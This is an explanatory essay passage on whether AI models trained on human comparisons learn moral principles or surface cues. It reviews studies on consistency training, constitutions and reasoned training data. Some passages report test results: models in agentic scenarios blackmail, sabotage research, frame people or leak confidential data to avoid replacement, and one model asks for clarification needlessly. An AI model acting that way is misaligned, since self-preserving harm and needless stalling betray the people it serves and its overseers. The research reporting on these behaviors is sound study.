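A developer could respond to these problems by training a model to be more consistent. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) show in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that this might achieve little. At Google DeepMind, they trained a small Gemma model to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, compared them in pairs, and was rewarded for the ones it preferred.

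No human raters took part in the training, but the model's judgments of arguments were close to people's. It agreed with human ratings 78.5% of the time on pairs of human-written arguments where it gave the same verdict whichever argument came first. The researchers then tested the model on new moral questions.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places, on ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
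| Gave indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator of a conflict, whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training made the model more decisive and less sensitive to order, but the model was as likely as before to side with whoever told the story. This is a serious failure of moral consistency. In a dispute between Dana and her friend, for example, the model might support whichever of them complained about the other.

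Consistency was also easy to improve without training. Putting four examples in the prompt reduced order flips to 2.1%, but raised the rate of accepting the user's framing to 29%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model pushed to give a verdict will use the easiest premise available, usually the one the user supplied. That is plausible, though they trained only one size of model and ran each version of the training once.

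The answers also used words like "must" and "should" much more often, because the model favored them when it judged its own arguments. Human raters who like confident answers could have a similar effect.

### Carrying a moral outlook to new cases

Models may still be able to learn a moral principle, even though the older ones that Schröder and colleagues tested mostly followed the wording. The best evidence comes from studies that train a model on one set of moral questions and test it on another.

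In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 119 ambiguous dilemmas and tested it on 50 others. In separate runs, they rewarded it for choosing the action that fitted one of three frameworks: utilitarianism (producing the most good), deontology (duties and prohibitions), or virtue ethics (good character). In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will. The dataset's utilitarian answer is to kill the soldier, which the other two frameworks forbid.

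Although the test prompts didn't mention any framework, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 after utilitarian training, and the deontological score rose from 0.207 to 0.657 after deontological training. Virtue ethics training didn't raise the virtue ethics score above its initial 0.586. The three scores always add up to 1 and compare the frameworks with one another, so 0.964 doesn't mean that the model made the utilitarian choice in 96% of the dilemmas.

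These results show that training on some dilemmas can change choices in others, but they are weak evidence that the model learned the frameworks. Another language model, not people, decided which action each framework favored. The reward included a bonus for using the framework's vocabulary. An and Du also report each training run's best score on the test dilemmas, which inflates the results. Finally, the frameworks disagreed on every test dilemma, so a model that usually chose to break a rule for the sake of a good outcome could have earned a high utilitarian score without weighing consequences.

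Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, made the tests less similar to the training. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They wrote four sets of principles, called constitutions. Three drew on consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism), deontology and virtue ethics, and the fourth required the model to defer to humans. Another model used each constitution to revise unsafe answers, and the researchers trained the original model on the revisions.

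The researchers trained some versions of the model on only one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts, after removing overlapping examples. These versions still became much safer on other kinds, such as requests for misinformation. Even the worst of them gave unsafe answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model.

Any sensible training might teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so the researchers also tested whether the models had learned the particular moral outlook. They asked the models whether they would say things like "I have a duty to follow certain moral rules". The consequentialist versions agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and the deontological versions did the opposite. This held even for the versions trained on only one kind of request. The results were less clear for the other constitutions,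 partly because the original model already agreed with virtue ethics.

Del Pinal and colleagues explain this by proposing that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its initial training text, and that later training brings one of them forward. A few hundred examples would then be enough to bring out a whole moral outlook that the model had already learned. However, endorsing a statement about duty is easier than acting on it in a hard case, and the revised answers may have contained some of the same language as the statements. The study also trained the model on written answers, not on comparisons.

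In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took two strong reward models and trained each on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the harmful answer always won. The two answers in each pair were similar in length and in how much they hedged, so neither cue could explain the labels. A different language model wrote the test pairs, in case the one that wrote the training pairs had left stylistic clues.

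Before this training, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful answer in the 799 test pairs. After training on medical advice, it did so in 86% of pairs on seven other topics, including law, careers and home repairs. After training on financial advice, the figure was 97%. As a control, the researchers trained the same model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the more polite one won. That model preferred harmful advice in only 9.5% of all test pairs, and in 22% of those on medical questions.

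So a reward model can learn something from comparisons that goes well beyond their topic and style. But the effect was limited on pairs of answers to open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The medically trained version preferred the harmful answer only 17% of the time, and the financially trained version 37%.

The reward model also already distinguished sound advice from harmful advice in every test pair, so training only had to reverse that distinction, which is probably easier than learning a new one. Ordinary raters also disagree with one another, and the answers they compare aren't matched for length and hedging.

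## Whether models should generalize by principle

Some models trained on a narrow set of examples carry a moral outlook over to new cases. Which outlook they should carry over is a separate question. If wording sways raters, a developer could train a model to ignore the wording, to respond to it as the raters do, or to follow whatever the raters decide after reconsidering.

### Three possible targets

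Suppose Dana tells a model that she broke her promise to help a friend move, and asks whether she did anything wrong. Most raters prefer a gentle answer that tells her not to worry about it over a blunt one that tells her to apologize. But when both answers are equally gentle, most raters prefer the one that recommends an apology. What should the model tell Dana?

A model could learn the principle that people who break a promise without a good excuse owe an apology. It might still say so gently, but the tone wouldn't determine its verdict. Raters would probably approve if someone pointed out that tone had influenced their own judgments, just as some people in the trolley experiments rejected the influence of physical contact once they noticed it. Copying an influence that raters would reject seems an odd way to respect them. A principle also helps in cases unlike any that raters have judged.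 Suppose an AI agent manages Dana's calendar and finds that she has promised the same Saturday to two people. A preference for gentle wording won't help the agent decide whom to disappoint, but a principle about promises at least directs it to what matters, such as whom she promised first and who is relying on her.

It is hard to know which principle to teach a model, because there may be no single principle behind a group's choices. When people compared two trolley emergencies, some favored killing one person to save the most lives, while others refused to kill at all.

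The model could instead copy the judgments as they are, and reassure Dana whenever the raters would. The best argument for this is that correcting the judgments requires someone to decide which ones are mistakes. People gave different verdicts on shooting one person to save several when "you" replaced "Jim" in the story, and philosophers disagree about whether that was an error. A developer who trains this difference out of a model takes a side in that dispute and replaces the raters' morality with the developer's own. Adding a cue to the losing answers in comparison data raises the same worry, because someone first has to decide that lists or flattery are cues.

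Unstable choices can be informative too. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater prefers one answer in 75% of contexts, it can be defensible to train on this as a weak preference, as long as the rater weighs legitimate considerations differently in each context. They don't extend this to choices that vary with surface wording or order.

But copying the majority isn't neutral either, because whoever words the question would control the advice. In the disease problem, a model that copied the majority would recommend the sure program to an official who asks about lives saved and the gamble to an official who asks about deaths.

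The remaining option is to train the model on the judgments that raters keep after reconsidering. Someone would show the raters that they favored reassurance in one comparison and an apology in the other, and ask whether they stand by both. If they give up the reassurance, the model learns to recommend an apology because the raters chose it, not because the developer did. If they keep it because they think an upset person needs comfort first, the model learns to offer comfort first. This fits Keswani and colleagues' view that an AI system should follow legitimate changes of mind and ignore noise.

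"Reconsidering" can mean many things. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, count reflective equilibrium among several philosophical proposals that remain "underdefined and disputed". They also mention an experiment in which Slovic and Tversky argued for one answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. A good argument for the other answer might have moved people the other way. Some conflicts also persist after reconsideration, as many did in *Fallible but improvable*.

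### From what people do to what models should do

A skeptic might say that people don't generalize by principle, so nobody should expect or require models trained on them to do so. "Expect" can mean either predict or demand, and the argument is easier to assess with the two meanings apart:

1. People's moral judgments depend partly on surface cues.
2. Comparison data record those judgments, including the influence of the cues.
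3. A model generalizes in the same way as the people whose judgments it learned from.
4. So we should not predict that a model trained on comparison data will generalize by principle.
5. A model need not meet a higher standard than the people who supplied its data.
6. So we should not require the model to generalize by principle.

The argument needs four premises, and different people reject different ones.

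| Premise | Who denies it, and why |
|---|---|
| People's judgments depend partly on surface cues | Defenders of moral grammar may grant some influence, but they think that shared rules do most of the work |
| Comparison data record those judgments | Supporters of reconsidered judgments reply that developers could record raters' second thoughts instead of their first answers |
| A model generalizes in the same way as the people it learned from | Supporters of learning the principle reply that training can cancel some errors and can use other sources, such as written principles |
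| A model need not meet a higher standard than those people | Supporters of learning the principle and supporters of reconsidered judgments both deny this, while supporters of copying accept it |

Someone who thinks people build their moral judgments on the spot can accept the first two premises and still want machines to judge better than people do.

The word "partly" makes the premise about surface cues easy to accept but weakens the prediction. If raters respond mostly to what Dana did and a little to the tone, a model could learn from their choices to respond to either one.

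Models don't generalize as people do, and their judgments can end up better or worse than their raters'. Training can cancel random mistakes. If each of 11 raters independently picks the better answer two-thirds of the time, the majority picks it about 88% of the time, so a model that learns the majority's choice will be more reliable than any single rater. An influence that most raters share, such as a liking for gentle wording, won't cancel out. Training can also make judgments worse, as when reward models favored jargon that people mildly disliked.

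Whether models should be held to the same standard as human raters is a moral question, so facts about raters can't settle it. People make arithmetic mistakes, and we don't want calculators to copy them. Morality may not have correct answers the way arithmetic does, but there are other reasons to expect more of a model. If wording sways a model, it gives bad advice to everyone who phrases the question that way, which is far more people than the few friends one person might advise. Users who discover which phrasing works can also get the verdict they want.

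### Why choices can't separate values from errors

All three targets require some way to distinguish what raters value from the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that no amount of data can reveal the difference without further assumptions.

They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores each action by how much the person values it, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behavior, mistakes included. The observer sees only the resulting behavior, called the policy π:

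p(R) = π

The task is to infer values, *R*, from behavior, π. For any behavior and any values, some planner would produce that behavior from those values, so behavior alone cannot rule out any values.

Imagine a rater named Maya who always picks the gentler of two answers that give equally good advice. At least four explanations fit.

| What Maya values | How she turns her values into choices | How a model that served her values would write |
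|---|---|---|
| Good advice and gentleness | She picks what she values | Gently |
| Only good advice | Gentle wording biases her | In whatever tone gets the advice across |
| Good advice and bluntness | She gets tone backwards and picks the one she likes less | Bluntly |
| Nothing | She picks gentle answers out of pure habit | In any way at all |

Here, all four explanations predict the same choice in every possible pair, so a new pair could not show which one is right, although it could for the stories about broken promises. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows everything the person would ever do, so further observation cannot help.

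The Bradley–Terry formula has the same limitation. Suppose training finds that gentleness adds 0.7 to an answer's score. That number is the sum of a part *v* that Maya values and a part *e* that is error, and the data determine only the sum:

v + e = 0.7

The split could be 0.7 and 0, 0 and 0.7, or even −0.7 and 1.4, which would mean she dislikes gentleness but has a strong bias toward it.

Some of these explanations are absurd, but preferring the simplest one doesn't solve the problem, for two reasons. (Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.)

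The first is that a sensible explanation is about as complex as its exact opposite. Define the reversed planner −p as the one that treats any values as *p* would treat their negatives. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A person who pursues *R* with planner *p* therefore behaves exactly like a person who values the opposite of *R* but mistakenly pursues the reverse of what they value. Turning one description into the other takes only a short extra instruction.

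The other reason is that some useless explanations are very simple. Any explanation of Maya's behavior contains enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much simpler than the behavior itself. A few extra lines of code can turn a description of her behavior into a useless explanation, such as that she values nothing and acts from habit, or that she values doing exactly what she does and never errs. A realistic explanation probably needs more code, because it has to specify each bias and its strength. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

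Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last point as a conjecture and argue for it informally. Their results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But even without the conjecture, the reversal argument shows that we can't use simplicity to distinguish Maya's values from their opposite.

In physics, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, it makes no practical difference which of two theories we use if they always make the same predictions. But two accounts of Maya's values can make the same predictions and still give a model different goals. A developer can therefore ignore the ambiguity when only trying to predict her next choice, but not when building a model to serve her values.

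People still manage to infer one another's values, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation, which they call normative assumptions. An AI system would need some too. Each of the three targets supplies one:

- **Learning the principle:** an influence is an error if the principle treats it as irrelevant.
- **Copying the judgments:** nothing the raters do is an error. (A developer could avoid this claim by saying that the model only imitates raters, but it would still act on their mistakes.)
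- **Using reconsidered judgments:** an influence is an error if the raters reject it when they notice it.

Asking Maya why she likes gentle answers would help, but her explanation is also behavior that the developer has to interpret. The developer must assume that she is sincere and understands herself reasonably well, and choice blindness shows that this isn't always true. Still, asking her assumes less than guessing whether gentleness matters, and it lets her correct the developer.

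### Whether good judgment needs principles

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, a moral particularist, argues that sound moral judgment doesn't depend on principles, because the same feature can matter differently in different cases. For example, having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if you learn that they stole it from a library.

A defender of principles can try to write the exception into the rule, so that it requires returning things to their rightful owner. Particularists expect the new rule to have exceptions too, and they doubt that anyone could list them all. If they are right, a model that applies one rule everywhere will sometimes judge wrongly, and people who judge two similar cases differently may have noticed something that the researcher missed.

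Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply that people learn to use words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be impossible if right acts had no pattern in common. A particularist could answer that the pattern exists but nobody can write it down, just as most people can recognize a friend's face but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to recognize it. That answer would favor learning from many judged cases over following a list of rules, but it wouldn't count against models that generalize by principle in the loose sense of responding to whatever makes an act right or wrong.

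Particularism doesn't justify judging by surface cues either. If two descriptions of a disease program describe the same program, a particularist has no more reason than anyone else to accept one and reject the other. But particularism does make it risky to decide in advance that a feature like tone is always a surface cue. For example, when a doctor tells a patient about a serious illness, speaking gently is part of treating the patient well.

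### Written principles with reasons

Developers can supply a normative assumption by writing it down. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its general-purpose Claude models to have. It mostly favors judgment over strict rules, for reasons a particularist would recognize. Rules make behavior easier to predict and check, but they often fail in situations nobody anticipated. The constitution therefore reserves absolute prohibitions for a few extreme cases, such as helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

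Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of separate principles. *Claude's new constitution* explains that Anthropic changed this approach because the company thinks models need to understand *why* it wants them to behave in certain ways if they are to judge well in new situations. Claude uses the new constitution to write training conversations and rank possible answers, so some comparisons come from a model applying written principles rather than from human raters.

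The principles come from Anthropic, which consulted outside experts and earlier Claude models. Supporters of copying worry about this situation, although anyone can read the principles and object to them, which is harder with assumptions hidden in a dataset. Askell and colleagues also hope that Claude will endorse the values after careful reflection, and they want to know if it disagrees. That resembles the third target, except that the model does the reconsidering instead of the raters.

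OpenAI gives its models a chain of command, made up of its Model Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It wants models to follow this chain even when some people would disagree with a particular result, because it values people's autonomy and intellectual freedom. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a constitution that favors judgment over rules should in principle cope better with new and changing circumstances.

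Written principles still need interpretation. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 queries that set principles in model specs against one another. They found thousands of cases in which the specs contradicted themselves or allowed more than one reading.

### Evidence that reasons help

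Askell and colleagues argue that unexplained rules can teach a model the wrong lesson. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that stated reasons can change what a model learns. They first trained two copies of a small language model on different documents explaining an assistant's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed those preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas like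 art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The cheese examples fit both explanations, so the reasons were needed to show which one applied. But the method worked for either value, so stating a reason helps a developer control how a model generalizes whether or not the reason is good.

Li and colleagues also tested a more serious case, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it and has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. After training on examples of good behavior with written-out reasoning, one model misbehaved in 48% of these tests and another in 14%. When the models first read documents about the principles and then trained on examples without the reasoning, the rates were 5% and 7%. With much more training data, the examples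 with reasoning worked as well as this method on one of the models.

To separate the effect of reasons from the effect of extra detail, the researchers compared three documents built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added explanations, and the third added more specific subrules until it was as long as the version with explanations. Both additions reduced misbehavior. The explanations did more to stop models from twisting a safety rule into an excuse for harm:

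| Document | Rate of twisted rules, Qwen2.5 | Rate of twisted rules, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

This is the best evidence that reasons add something beyond detail, though it also shows that more detailed rules can have some of the same effect.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4. In tests where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in very similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also tended to include the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

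Training on even less similar examples worked at least as well. In these, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The rate fell to about 1%, with a small fraction of the data. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved more than the reasons in the answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those reasons. Still, a model that had learned only the surface of these conversations would be unlikely to behave better in such different situations.

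Most of these tests concern what an AI does when its own goals or survival are at stake. The experiments don't show whether reasons also make a model's moral advice less sensitive to wording.

Examples that embody a principle can also teach surface patterns. A team at Google DeepMind adapted these methods for Gemini 3 Flash and found that the traits they taught carried over to quite different situations. But when they tried to teach the model to ask for clarification of unclear requests, it learned to ask all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?", although each example was reasonable by itself. The team also found that early versions of the model that read about the desired traits learned to list them before learning to act on them.

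### Principles from the raters' own reasons

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) extracts principles from raters' explanations of their choices and from statements that people in the PRISM study wrote about how AI should behave. With this method, developers don't have to write the principles themselves. A language model turns each explanation into a general principle. The researchers then group similar principles, summarize each group and keep the ones that score best. Principles from explanations score well if they predict raters' choices, and those from general statements score well if they are close to what many people wrote.

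One of their examples shows why explanations are useful. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and two answers politely ask what this means. The rater preferred the longer one, which named the two nonsense words. The rater explained that the other answer seemed a little snarky and dismissive, partly because it asked the user to rephrase the question "in English". Without this explanation, one might infer from the choice that the rater likes detail.

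This rater saw a considerate tone as a legitimate reason to prefer an answer. If Maya gave the same explanation, a developer would have some grounds for treating her preference for gentle answers as a value. But raters can sincerely defend an answer they rejected, so a single explanation isn't conclusive.

Bell and colleagues also note that raters' explanations leave out principles that models already follow. People who rarely see a dangerous answer rarely have reason to object to one, so the researchers add the general statements. In a survey, people preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from choices alone and considered it more morally grounded. Models trained on either constitution performed about the same on standard benchmarks, but the one trained with people's reasons and stated values emphasized ethics and safety more. So there is stronger evidence that people like these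 principles than that the principles improve generalization.

### Reward models that follow a stated principle

An ordinary reward model has to infer what raters cared about. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model that reads a principle along with the answers and scores them by that principle. The same model can reward short answers for one purpose and detailed answers for another.

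Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about logic, content, structure, style and tone, 150 for training and 50 for testing. Four language models ranked answers by each principle, and an algorithm combined their rankings into an answer key. Two people checked each test ranking, and the researchers kept only the rankings both accepted. The answer key therefore comes mostly from AI models applying the researchers' principles.

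The reward model ordered pairs of answers correctly 81.9% of the time on the new principles, about as often as GPT-4.1. A version trained and tested without the principles was correct 67.4% of the time. This gap is weak evidence for stating principles because it was nearly guaranteed. When the correct ranking depends on whether the principle favors brevity or detail, a model that isn't given the principle can't reliably rank the answers.

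When the model gave its scores without first writing out its reasoning, its accuracy fell to 73.9%. Reasoning evidently helped the model apply a principle, but applying a principle is different from knowing why it is a good one.

The researchers also used a benchmark that includes pairs of answers in which the correct one is short and plain and the wrong one is detailed and well formatted. They told every model to put accuracy before style. Their reward model chose correctly in 84.4% of these hard cases, while a leading conventional reward model did so in 52.6%, hardly better than chance. Conventional reward models aren't built to follow such instructions, so the result shows an advantage of using one that is. However, the underlying language model scored 74.4% without the new training.

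Most of the 200 principles concern good writing, not right and wrong. Some reward an encouraging tone, which would be a surface cue under many moral principles. With a model like this, the user chooses the principle. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to the models that write answers, training them to reason about principles supplied only at the time of use. The improvement extended to medical and financial principles outside the training domains. Neither approach helps a developer decide which principles are right.

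### Repeated and reworded questions

Developers can also keep relying on raters but check their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some comparison items in a later session, showing others in different but equivalent wording, and randomizing the order. They would exclude answers that seem to reflect no preference or give them less weight. They would improve the question and interpret the answers cautiously where raters seem to have constructed a preference on the spot.

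The principle behind these checks is that equivalent questions deserve the same answer. That moral assumption is hardly controversial, but someone still has to decide which questions are equivalent, and that decision was debatable for the two requests about a nuclear reactor. The checks also don't give raters or models any reasons. Dropping inconsistent raters changed some majority verdicts in PluriHarms, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better.

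A rater can also be consistent while answering the wrong question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while other raters take it to mean "emotionally supportive". Repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the difference. It wouldn't flag Maya either, since she picks the gentle answer every time. A developer would have to show her the pattern and ask whether she thinks she should answer that way.
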